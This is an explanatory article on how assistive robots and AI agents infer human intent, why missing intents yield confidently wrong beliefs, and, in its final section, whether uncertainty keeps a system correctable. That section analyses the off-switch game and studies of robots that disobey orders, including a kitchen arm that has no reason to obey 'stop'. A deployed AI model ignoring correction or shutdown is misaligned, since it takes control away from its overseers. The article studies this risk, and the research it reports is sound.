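# Trusting learned models of human intent when some possible intents are unknown

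## How an assistive system infers what a person wants

Intent inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. Engineers need it wherever a machine helps with a job that a person is still doing or has only outlined. Examples include a robot arm on a wheelchair, a remotely operated gripper in a warehouse, and a software agent that acts on a short written request. In robotics, the usual setting is shared autonomy, in which a person and an automatic system share control of one machine. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace the idea to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and helped with it.

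A robot arm with seven joints can move in more ways than a joystick has directions, so a person steering one often has to switch between control modes just to pick something up. A system that shared control and could identify the target could do most of that steering.

For example, a person at a kitchen table might steer such an arm with a joystick. The designers gave the system two goals, a cup on the left and a bowl on the right. The person sometimes wants a sponge that lies further to the left, but the system does not represent the sponge as a goal.

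An *intent* is what the person is trying to achieve in the current task. It can be a goal, such as reaching the cup, or a cost function, which is a score that the person's actions tend to keep low. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) write both kinds as costs. A goal's cost is the arm's distance from it, summed along the path, while a neural network trained on demonstrations gives the cost for a skill such as pouring. The *intent set* contains every intent the system considers possible, here the cup and the bowl. An intent outside the set, such as the sponge, is a *missing intent*. The system's *belief* assigns a probability to each intent in the set, and these probabilities always sum to one.

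### From actions to a belief

To get from joystick movements to a belief, the system needs a model of how people act when they want something. The standard choice is the noisily rational model. It assumes that a person usually, but not always, picks actions that serve the intent, and that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action | intent) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the action under that intent)

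The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The system scores every action open to the person this way, then scales the scores to sum to one. β sets how closely the model assumes the person follows the intent. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the system can't learn the intent from behaviour. At a high β, the model gives nearly all the probability to the action that best serves the intent. According to Zurek and colleagues, earlier inference-based methods typically fix β at 1.

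Bayes' rule then turns the model around, from "how likely is this action if the person wants the cup?" to "how likely is the cup, given this action?":

new belief in an intent ∝ P(action | intent) × old belief in that intent

Suppose the person does want the cup, and can push the joystick left, ahead or right. With β = 1 and some simple costs, the model gives these probabilities:

| Push | Cost if cup | Probability if cup | Cost if bowl | Probability if bowl |
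|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.09 |
| Ahead | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Right | 2 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.67 |

The system starts with a belief of 0.5 in each goal. The person then pushes left, which has probability 0.67 if they want the cup and 0.09 if they want the bowl. Multiplying each probability by 0.5 and scaling the results to sum to 1 gives a belief of 0.88 in the cup. A second push to the left raises it to 0.98. A push straight ahead would not have changed the belief, because it is equally likely under both goals. With β = 2, the first push alone would have raised the belief to 0.98, so β determines how quickly the system becomes confident in a goal.

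Working systems differ mainly in their cost function. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) studied people steering a cursor and penalized each input for pointing away from the goal (weight 0.7) and for being too strong or too weak (weight 0.3). They fitted these weights, and a β of 10, to 1,968 recorded movements with known goals. On 194 other movements, the most probable goal was correct 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along the path, 91.2% at halfway and 98.7% at three quarters.

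Predictions also depend on how much of the person's past movement the system uses. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) compared a predictor that always picks the object nearest the hand with one that takes account of where the movement began. When the cost function has a simple quadratic form, the second predictor judges each goal by the extra cost of the person's route. This is the cost of the path so far plus the minimum cost of finishing it, minus the minimum cost of going from the start to the goal. The goal becomes exponentially less likely as the extra cost grows. On recordings of eight people reaching for the farther of two objects, this predictor identified the right object for much more of the movement than the nearest-object rule, which often switched to the right one only at the end.

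### From a belief to control

A belief helps nobody until the machine acts on it. The most common way of acting is policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, set out as a general framework for assistance. The machine executes a weighted average:

executed command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share of control. Many older techniques are special cases of this blending. A gripper that takes over once it is close to an object uses a blend in which α jumps from 0 to 1. A guide that holds a tool near a fixed path blends the person's movement with the projection of that movement onto the path.

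Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on confidence in the prediction. Confidence can mean closeness to the predicted goal or the probability of that goal. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of the whole belief, a measure of how spread out it is, scaled to run from 1 (all goals equally likely) to 0 (one goal certain). The controller plans a short stretch of movement that balances following the person's command against heading for the inferred goals. The first aim gets a weight equal to the entropy, and the second gets the rest. In the kitchen example, the entropy starts at 1, so the person has full control. It falls to 0.53 after one push of the joystick to the left and 0.13 after two, so the weight on the inferred goals rises from 0 to 0.47 and then 0.87.

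People gain a lot when the system infers their intent correctly. Genua and colleagues had 20 participants pick items out of a tote with a remote arm. The system tracked their gaze as well as the joystick, and it reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds on average. Picking an item took 4.4 seconds, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two other controllers that set the machine's share of control by distance. In a cursor study with 12 participants, Farhadi and colleagues found that the machine's share rose from 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 as the system's confidence grew. The success rate was 98.3%, compared with 72.1% without help. Both studies are small, but that is normal in this field. Hagenow and colleagues found a median of ten participants among the evaluations they surveyed that had more than two.

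When the inference is wrong, the same mechanism works against the person. In their 2012 study, Dragan and Srinivasa compared a timid blend, in which the machine never took full control, with an aggressive one that took over once its confidence passed a threshold. A wrong prediction added about 30 seconds to tasks that averaged 28 seconds. The aggressive blend was faster overall only if the machine was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That threshold is rough because the study had only eight participants, but it shows that strong assistance helps only if errors are rare, so someone has to know the error rate.

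### When nobody has written the intents down

An agent built on a language model has no list of goals anywhere in its code. Somebody types "clean up the sales spreadsheet", and the agent starts removing duplicate rows or repairing dates. The scheme still fits. The request plays the part of the joystick push, since people who want duplicates gone are likelier to phrase it this way than people who want a new chart. What the model absorbed in training plays the part of the starting belief. Its choice of a next step can then be written as a sum over intents:

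P(next step | request) = Σ P(next step | intent, request) × P(intent | request)

*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) gives the same description of household robots that learn a person's routines and predict the next action directly. Such a predictor does not name goals, but it can be interpreted as averaging over them, even if no one could find the separate terms of that average inside the network. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes part of such an unwritten set of goals visible by having a language model propose likely goals many times and counting how often each one comes up.

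Unlike the robot arm's set of possible intents, the agent's unwritten set has no clear boundary. The sponge has a probability of exactly zero in the arm's belief, while an unusual wish about a spreadsheet may have a tiny probability that more evidence could in principle raise. If the agent acts on its leading interpretation after one sentence, it never gets that evidence, and the person is no better off than if the probability had been zero.

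### Which intent, and whether any

An assistive system can be uncertain about which of the known intents is correct and about whether any of them is. Fu and colleagues distinguish a robot's uncertainty about the person's current goal from its uncertainty about which goals the person might be considering.

The belief covers only the uncertainty about which intent in the set the person has. After two pushes to the left, the 0.98 for the cup is the probability of the cup *if the person wants the cup or the bowl*. The plain probability of the cup is 0.98 times the chance that the person's intent is in the set, given what they have done so far. If that chance is 0.7, the result is 0.69, a much weaker reason to take over the arm. The standard update does not estimate this chance and in effect treats it as 1.

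The trustworthiness of such a model therefore depends on whether the true intent is in the set, whether the model picks it if it is, and whether the system can detect when the model has not picked it.

Most published accuracy figures measure how well a system picks from a list of known goals. Every test movement behind the 98.7% reported by Farhadi and colleagues led to a goal on the list. The 16% threshold has the same limit, because participants always reached for one of two objects that the system knew, and they could correct a wrong guess by moving closer to the right object. Picking from known goals is still difficult. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some users move the arm one joint at a time, which a cost based on path length does not describe, and in some rearranged scenes their predictor favoured the wrong object.

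A system's accuracy in picking the right intent from a set is no evidence that the set is complete. Completeness depends on whether the designers foresaw what people would turn out to want, and a test that draws its tasks from the designers' own list cannot measure that.

Detecting a failure is a separate ability. An arm that doesn't have the sponge among its known goals, but stops helping when the person's movements fit neither the cup nor the bowl, does less harm than one that carries on to the cup. A belief over two goals can't represent "neither", so the arm needs another signal. Zurek and colleagues' method, confidence-aware shared autonomy, gets that signal by estimating β from the person's behaviour instead of fixing it.

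### How common the fixed set still is

Inferring a goal from a list is only one branch of shared autonomy. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues classified, 32 blended inputs and 22 inferred intents or goals. Researchers in that branch repeatedly describe a complete, fixed set of goals as the norm. Fu and colleagues write in September 2026 that most existing approaches assume a static set known in advance. Patel and Chernova divide unprompted robot assistance into seven problems and cite earlier work on all of them except building the set of goals.

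Papers from 2026 support this. Genua and colleagues define the person's goal as a member of a finite set, which has six goals in their experiment. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) applies the Bayes update to "all possible goals", with a policy for each, and presents this as the standard pipeline. Farhadi and colleagues say they relax the assumption of predefined goal sets, but their system still assigns probabilities over a finite list of goals. In their proof that assistance should grow with certainty, they model certainty as probability moving onto the true goal, so the true goal must be on the list.

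The choice of which actions to analyse can also introduce the assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies an assistance game, a formal model in which the human knows the objective and the robot has to learn it while helping. In the paper's running example, the human is building one of two block shapes. The analysis leaves out moves such as placing a block far away from the others, because they are exponentially less likely under every hypothesis. That is a fair simplification if the human certainly wants one of the two shapes, but if the human might want a third, the stray block would be the most informative move.

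Some systems don't need a predefined list of goals. *GUIDER* (2026) spreads its belief over the grasps that are feasible in the scene, but it still doesn't cover an intent to push something or wipe the table. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, use a camera on the arm to find graspable objects during the task, so their system would include the sponge. They tested it with 18 people against a system that relied on a list supplied in advance. The two performed about equally well when the list was perfect. When the list was incomplete or wrong, the system that relied on it hindered the participants and frustrated them greatly.

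## Why a missing intent produces confident mistakes

Belsare and colleagues saw that a system can work against the person when its set of known intents is incomplete. This happens because its belief only reflects how likely the known intents are relative to each other.

Suppose the person at the kitchen table wants the sponge and pushes the joystick towards it ten times. The sponge lies beyond the cup, so each push is more probable if the person wants the cup (say 0.3) than if they want the bowl (say 0.1). If the arm starts with a belief of 0.5 in each goal, the first push raises its belief in the cup to 0.75, and each further push triples the odds in favour of the cup.

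| Pushes | Probability of all of them if cup | Probability of all of them if bowl | Odds for the cup | Belief in the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.001 | 27 to 1 | 0.964 |
| 5 | 0.00243 | 0.00001 | 243 to 1 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.0000059 | 0.0000000001 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.99998 |

The cup is a poor explanation of these pushes. Someone who wanted the cup would have about a six-in-a-million chance of making ten in a row. The belief in the cup still rises because the bowl is an even worse explanation, and the scaling step keeps only the ratio of their probabilities. Every belief in the table would be the same if each push had probability 0.003 under the cup and 0.001 under the bowl.

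A model that included the sponge would have fitted far better. If people who want the sponge make this push 80% of the time, the probability of ten in a row is 0.107, about 18,000 times the probability under the cup. Even a system that gave the sponge a starting probability of one in a thousand would have ended up 97% sure of it. The arm's model lacked the sponge, so the same pushes made it nearly certain of the cup. To detect the poor fit, the arm would need to compute a separate quantity, such as an estimate of β.

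### Why more data makes it worse

The ten pushes are an instance of a general result about Bayesian inference, which uses a measure of how far a model is from the truth. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the actions people really take, of the log ratio between an action's true probability and the probability the model gives it:

D(truth, model) = Σ P(action | truth) × ln [P(action | truth) / P(action | model)]

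The divergence is zero if the model matches the truth exactly and positive otherwise. In the kitchen, suppose the person makes the leftward push 80% of the time and some other push 20% of the time. The cup model assigns these pushes probabilities of 30% and 70%, and the bowl model assigns them 10% and 90%. The divergence is then 0.53 for the cup model and 1.36 for the bowl model.

Each push adds a log ratio to the log odds, and over many pushes the average addition approaches the difference between the two divergences, here 0.83. The odds for the cup therefore grow by a factor of about 2.3 per push, slower than the tripling in the table, where all ten pushes went left. After 20 typical pushes, they are about 16 million to 1. The odds depend only on the difference between the divergences, so they don't reflect how badly the cup, the best known goal, fits the pushes, which its own divergence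 of 0.53 measures.

Wu and Martin (2020) describe the general case in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. When the truth lies outside the model, the belief concentrates, under suitable conditions, on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the set of intents is complete, that hypothesis is the true intent, and more data resolves the uncertainty. But when the true intent is missing from the set, more data makes the system more confident in a wrong one. Requiring more than 99% confidence before the machine takes over only delays this mistake by a few inputs from the person.

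A robot that gathers evidence more cleverly can make the mistake sooner. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) has the robot choose actions that lead to situations where the person's next move best distinguishes the possible goals. Those goals come from a hand-written bank of policies, and the paper lists reducing this dependence as future work. If the true goal is missing from the bank, a situation that sharply separates the cup from the bowl can push the robot's belief towards one of them in fewer moves.

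For a short list of goals, the "suitable conditions" are met if the pushes are independent draws from one fixed distribution and one goal is strictly closest to the truth. Real pushes meet the first condition only roughly, since people react to what the arm does. For large or flexible sets of hypotheses, the result can fail. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which about half the points scattered around a flat line and the rest lay exactly on it. Their model wrongly assumed equal scatter everywhere but included the correct flat line. Bayesian inference from 100 points still overfitted, producing a curve that predicted badly. It did well when given only the scattered points.

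More data does not always fix this. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* proves that there are problems in which the best available classifier is wrong 20% of the time and Bayesian classification stays wrong nearly 36% of the time, however large the sample. Their construction has one good classifier and infinitely many worse ones. In any sample, some of the worse ones happen to make no errors, so Bayesian classification gives them more weight than the good one. Two possible goals on a table are too few for this to happen. A system that searches a huge space of cost functions is less protected and may not even settle on the closest wrong answer.

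### Two models that are equally wrong

A belief can become extreme even when there is no reason to prefer one hypothesis over the other. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simplest example, a model assumes that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8. The coin is actually fair, so both hypotheses are equally far from the truth.

Each head multiplies the odds for the 0.8 hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 tosses with 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in 37% of runs. More tosses don't fix this, because the typical gap between heads and tails grows roughly with the square root of the number of tosses. At 10,000 tosses, the probability that the odds favour one hypothesis by at least 2 to the power of 50 is still more than 0.32.

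If a salt cellar sits midway between the cup and the bowl but is missing from the intent set, someone steering towards it might make small corrections to the left and right about equally often. The belief can then put nearly all its probability on the cup in one trial and on the bowl in another, depending on chance. These opposite results would suggest that an intent is missing, but a system that resets its belief for each task never compares them.

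If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the 0.8 hypothesis is closer to the truth and the belief eventually settles on it, but more slowly than it would with a correct model. After 50 tosses, the belief fails to favour 0.8 in about one run in ten, which would almost never happen if 0.8 were the true chance. If the model allows every probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the problem in this example disappears because the model includes the true value.

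### When the closest wrong intent is good enough

A misspecified model can still be useful if its closest hypothesis gives the right answer for the task. If the person wants a glass right beside the cup, help towards the cup is useful for most of the way. The closest hypothesis sometimes gives the right answer in statistics too. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that in ordinary linear regression, the model closest to the truth in KL divergence also has the smallest squared errors of any model in the set. Wu and Martin mention a family of models in which the closest one has exactly the right mean, even if the rest of the distribution is wrong.

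Recent work gives similar guarantees for inferred intents, usually in terms of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person whose behaviour fits a slightly wrong version of the true reward. The reward learned from that person works in new environments about as well as the person would, apart from the usual error of learning from limited data. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) covers rewards that the system's known features can only approximate, and keeps a performance guarantee by widening its confidence bounds to allow for the mismatch. Both results depend on a limit on the size of the mismatch, and the designers of a kitchen robot have no such limit for wishes they did not foresee.

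Even when the favoured answer is useful, the model's confidence in it can be badly wrong. Wu and Martin cite a proof that a range of values meant to contain the best answer 95% of the time can contain it far less often, with no lower limit on the percentage. The remedy they discuss raises each probability to a power below 1 before updating, so that every observation counts for less. With a power of 0.4, the ten pushes towards the sponge would give odds of 81 to 1 for the cup instead of 59,049 to 1. This slower growth may give a person time to stop the arm. But the cup is still the favourite, and after 25 pushes the odds are back at 59,049 to 1.

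### The drawer and the notepad

Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, give an example of what happens when a machine acts on its belief about a person's goal. A person steering a seven-jointed robot arm wants to open a drawer. The system uses Bayesian goal inference with policy blending, and the only goals it knows are a notepad and a roll of tape. The notepad is next to the drawer.

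Both the drawer and the notepad are in front of the arm, so at first the assistance moves it the right way. Meanwhile, the machine's belief that the person wants the notepad grows, since the person's inputs fit the notepad much better than the tape. When the paths separate, the person steers towards the drawer while the machine steers towards the notepad. The arm gets stuck between the conflicting commands, although the person can open the drawer without assistance.

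The blending formula shows how such a deadlock can arise. If the person pushes sideways towards the drawer with strength 1 and the machine pushes the opposite way with strength 1, the executed sideways command is (1 − α) − α, or 1 − 2α. At α = 0.5 the command is zero, so the arm doesn't move sideways. At any higher α the arm moves away from the drawer.

Steering harder may not help. Moving towards a known object can correct a wrong guess because the model counts the movement as evidence for that object, but the model has no hypothesis for the drawer. A push towards the drawer lowers the model's belief in the notepad only if the push is more probable for someone reaching for the tape than for someone reaching for the notepad. Even then, the push first has to overcome the certainty that built up during the shared part of the path, while the assistance was working well. A designer who watched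 only those first seconds would not have seen the problem.

The drawer example comes from an appendix, where Jonnavittula and Losey use it to explain why their experiment with ten participants did not test the Bayesian system on unknown tasks. The example shows that deadlock can happen, but not how often. Belsare and colleagues' user study is better evidence that incomplete lists harm real users.

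### Missing goals, missing features and wrong models of people

In the sponge and drawer examples, the person wants a particular thing that the system has no entry for. The same gap occurs when a goal is a list of conditions to satisfy and the system's list lacks some of them. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gives language models a planning problem in which the robot has only some of the person's goals, and asks them to work out the full list. In one prompt, it tells the models that the robot's goals are a subset of the person's. This removes much of the difficulty, since an assistive system normally gets no warning that its list is incomplete.

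A system can also know every destination and lack something the person cares about on the way there. This is a missing feature of the cost. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied an arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. The arm's cost is a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's distance from the table, and the standard method adjusts each weight after a push:

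new weight = old weight − step size × (feature value after the push − feature value before)

In one example, a robot arm's cost function has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but none for the cup's angle. When the person pushes down to keep the cup near the table, the distance falls, the weight on that feature rises, and the arm learns the right behaviour. When the person instead corrects the arm to keep the cup upright, the correction also changes the cup's distance from the table. The formula treats this side effect as the purpose of the push, so the weight on distance shifts even though the person doesn't care about distance, and the arm's path begins to oscillate.

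Adding goals would not fix this, because keeping a cup upright is a way of moving, not a destination. Tracking uncertainty over the weights doesn't fix it either. Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. Adding features helps if one of them is the right one. Otherwise, it can make the failure harder to see, because with more features, some combination of weights will explain almost any single push fairly well, and the misfit looks like slight clumsiness on the person's part. It may take many varied corrections before no combination fits them all. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) repeats the warning that corrections outside a robot's hypotheses can mislead it if it takes them at face value.

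Even when the set of goals and features is complete, the system may have a wrong model of how people act. The noisily rational model normalizes its scores over all the actions open to the person, so it requires a correct list of those actions. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

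Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people in four small grid worlds, where a path to a goal could cross lava. The true reward was always among the robot's hypotheses, so any damage came from false assumptions about which paths the person could have shown it. They measured this damage as the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The typical loss was zero, because both robots often chose the same path. When the person could show the best path, robots tended to be overconfident if they assumed too few alternatives and underconfident if they assumed too many. So a wrong model of people, unlike the missing sponge, can make a system underconfident.

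The worst results came when the person could not show the best path, the robot assumed they could, and the robot's list of the person's options left out some of the real ones. The average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list included everything the person could do. A few extreme cases, with losses up to 24.7, account for much of the higher average. In one example, the person picked the less bad of two poor paths. The robot's list contained only better paths, so the choice looked like the worst available, and the robot concluded that the person wanted long paths and as much lava as possible. The experiments are small, with 24 random cases per type of error and no human participants, but they show that a system can infer the opposite of what someone wants even when the true intent is in its set of possible intents.

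### How wrong a model of people can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) derived how much error the standard models of people can tolerate. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. If the inferred reward only has to identify the best course of action, the noisily rational model still works for anyone who sometimes tries every action and picks the best one most often. If the reward has to rank all courses of action correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong β. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error.

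A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the reward, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same conclusion. But these results concern what a system infers from unlimited data. An assistive arm acts after a few seconds, and by then a β that is too high may already have made it much too confident.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes later. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the resulting error can be, using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action identically. Even a tiny error in the discount rate can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, and at that distance the two are nearly unrelated.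 A slightly wrong model of what each action leads to can cause an equally large error.

The result for discounting comes from payments that leave no trace in behaviour. Give every situation a value Φ, and at each step add to the person's reward

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is the discount rate. Over a whole path, discounted at the same γ, all these payments cancel except the one that depends on the starting point. They give the person no reason to act differently, so an observer can't tell whether the reward includes them. If the observer assumes a slightly different rate, the payments no longer cancel. What remains is the difference between the two rates multiplied by a sum of later Φ values. Since Φ can be as large as one likes, even a tiny difference can swamp the real reward.

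This is a worst-case result. It proves that the inference fails badly for some rewards, not that it fails for most of the rewards people have. It also doesn't contradict the reassuring result about a person who follows a slightly wrong reward, because that result assumes that the two *rewards* are close. Skalse and Abate start from *behaviour* that is close to what the model expects, and show that nearly identical behaviour can come from very different rewards.

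Both of their papers note that a smaller set of possible rewards could remove the bad cases. For example, if the designers know that only a single step earns reward, a wrong discount rate may do no harm. A short list of goals offers similar protection. But the protection works only if the true reward is on the list, and every reward the designers remove makes a missing intent more likely. Designers therefore have to weigh the protection a small set gives against odd human behaviour against the risk of leaving out a wish they didn't foresee.

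These errors need different remedies, but behaviour alone often can't show which one a system is making. Ten pushes towards the sponge could come from a person who wants the sponge and steers well, or from one who wants the cup and steers badly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simpler explanation does not, in general, resolve this ambiguity. It proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, and learning from those examples how behaviour relates to reward. In the kitchen, that could mean asking the person to fetch the cup a few times. If they steer straight to it, bad steering becomes a much less likely explanation for the ten pushes.

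## Whether uncertainty about intent keeps a system correctable

A robot arm that wrongly believes the person wants the cup does limited harm if it stops when the person tells it to. Designers can make stopping a fixed rule, but some AI safety researchers have argued that it can also follow from how the system infers intent. A system that is unsure what the person wants, and expects the person to know better, serves its own objective by accepting correction. The proof is correct, but the system has a reason to defer only if at least one of the intents it considers would make stopping the right thing to do.

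### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the argument to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The result rests on five premises:

- The robot's only objective is the value to the person.
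- The robot doesn't know U, but has a belief over its possible values.
- The person knows whether U is positive or negative and decides accordingly.
- The robot's model of the person includes this, so it treats their decision as evidence about U.
- Waiting costs nothing.

A person who decides correctly allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so a robot that waits gets either U or 0, whichever is larger. Writing E for the average over the robot's belief, its three options are worth:

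acting = E[U]

switching off = 0

deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Deferring is therefore worth at least max(E[U], 0), the value of the better alternative. Deferring is strictly better if the belief assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that could book its owner an expensive hotel. If the value of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because the owner approves 60% of the time and then gains 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure of approval, and asking is worth only slightly more than booking at once (40.5 compared with 40).

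The same reasoning shows that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The person's decision is informative only because it depends on U. If the robot's model assumed that a helpful robot was as likely to be switched off as a harmful one, waiting would have no advantage.

### People who sometimes make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. For a belief in the shape of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

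gain from deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because the person's choices depend on U. Deferring is worthwhile if the robot is very uncertain and the person's choices follow U closely. It isn't worthwhile for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

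Neth points out that the assistant might mishear a "yes" as a "no" or the reverse. In the second hotel example, asking has an advantage of only 0.5, and a mishearing rate of just over 1.2% eliminates it. Neth also questions whether an AI system would always value information. The proof assumes a system that maximizes expected value and is certain to update its belief by Bayes' rule. A system that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid information that could mislead it, and exact Bayesian updating requires too much computation for large problems.

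Too much uncertainty about a person's preference can make a robot less useful, so designers can't simply maximize uncertainty to keep it correctable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy report of the person's preference. It produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the report justified. Uncertainty beyond that level gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

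In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) replaced the robot's assumed belief about a person's preferences with one learned by a machine-learning model from the person's choices, such as between two risotto recipes. The person in their model sometimes can't tell similar options apart and picks at random. They found that the robot defers to such a person only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

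### When no known intent makes stopping right

In the kitchen, suppose the arm is about to slide the cup towards the person. The move is worth 4 if the person wants the cup and 2 if they want the bowl, because it clears the way to the bowl. The arm's model gives each a probability of 0.5. But the person wants the sponge, and sliding the cup would knock the sponge into a pan of hot oil, so the true value is −10.

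In the arm's model, acting is worth 3. Deferring is worth the same, because U is positive under both known intents, so a person who decides correctly would always approve. The arm therefore has no reason to prefer either option.

Once the model allows for human mistakes, the tie breaks the wrong way, in favour of acting without deferring. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) analyse a person who makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability. The value of deferring is the total value of the good and bad actions the person allows, with bad actions counting as negative. If the arm expects a wrong choice 5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, which is less than the 3 from acting, so the arm acts.

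| Belief about the value of sliding the cup | Acting | Deferring, no mistakes | Deferring, 5% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 2, equally likely | 3 | 3 | 2.85 |
| The same, but with a 2% chance of −10 | 2.74 | 2.94 | 2.78 |
| Certainly −10 (the truth) | −10 | 0 | −0.5 |

The arm in the first row assigns equal probability to the two known intents, but this uncertainty gives it no reason to defer because the best action is the same under both. In the second row, a small probability of a harmful outcome, about 1.6%, is enough to make deferring the better choice.

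If the person does say "stop", the order can only be a mistake under the arm's model. With a fixed error rate, the mistake is equally likely under both intents, so the belief stays at 0.5 in each. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, people make mistakes more often when less value is lost. The order then raises the belief in the bowl to 0.87 and lowers the expected value of sliding the cup from 3 to 2.3. The arm draws a false conclusion from the order and still has no reason to obey it.

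A system that starts with a reason to defer can lose it as evidence accumulates, because when its set of possible intents is incomplete, its belief tends to settle on the closest wrong intent. After ten pushes towards the sponge, the arm's belief in the bowl was about 1 in 59,000. Suppose that going to the cup is worth 1 if the person wants the cup and −1 if they want the bowl. Deferring is then better only if the person's error rate is lower than the arm's belief in the bowl, so the arm would have to expect the person to make fewer than about one mistake in 59,000 decisions.

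### Obedience and value

Analyzing a single decision leaves out how the system formed its belief. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can carry out each one or do something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. Only the person knows the weights, so the robot estimates them from the orders. Milli and colleagues measured the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the average extra reward it earns compared with always obeying.

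If the robot's model is correct, acting on the mean of its belief about the weights is never worse, on average, than blind obedience. It is better if the person makes mistakes, because a long series of orders can reveal what they want more reliably than the latest order does. But the robot can only do better than blind obedience by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it eventually follows orders only when they are the best available action. People who make more mistakes gain more from such a robot in the long run, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

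This case for disobedience depends on the model. Milli and colleagues prove that the robot follows an order only if some possible set of weights would make it optimal. In their example, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights are, one of the outer two actions scores at least as well as the middle one, so the middle one is never the single best choice. If a person orders it because of something the features leave out, the robot will not do it. Telling the arm to stop when it is about to slide the cup is an order of this kind.

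Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong features. The person's preferences depended on ten features, and each step offered ten actions. The robot used the feature weights that made the person's past orders most probable. (Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so a higher value means a more random person, and their β of 2 corresponds to 0.5.) Robots with missing features obeyed less than they would have with the correct model, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra features obeyed more and eventually reached the full autonomy advantage.

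Extra features help because they give the robot more ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to err on the side of obedience until models are better. They also found that a robot using the most probable weights behaves the same even if it assumes the wrong β. A robot that averages over its belief, which is optimal when the model is correct, may behave differently if β is wrong.

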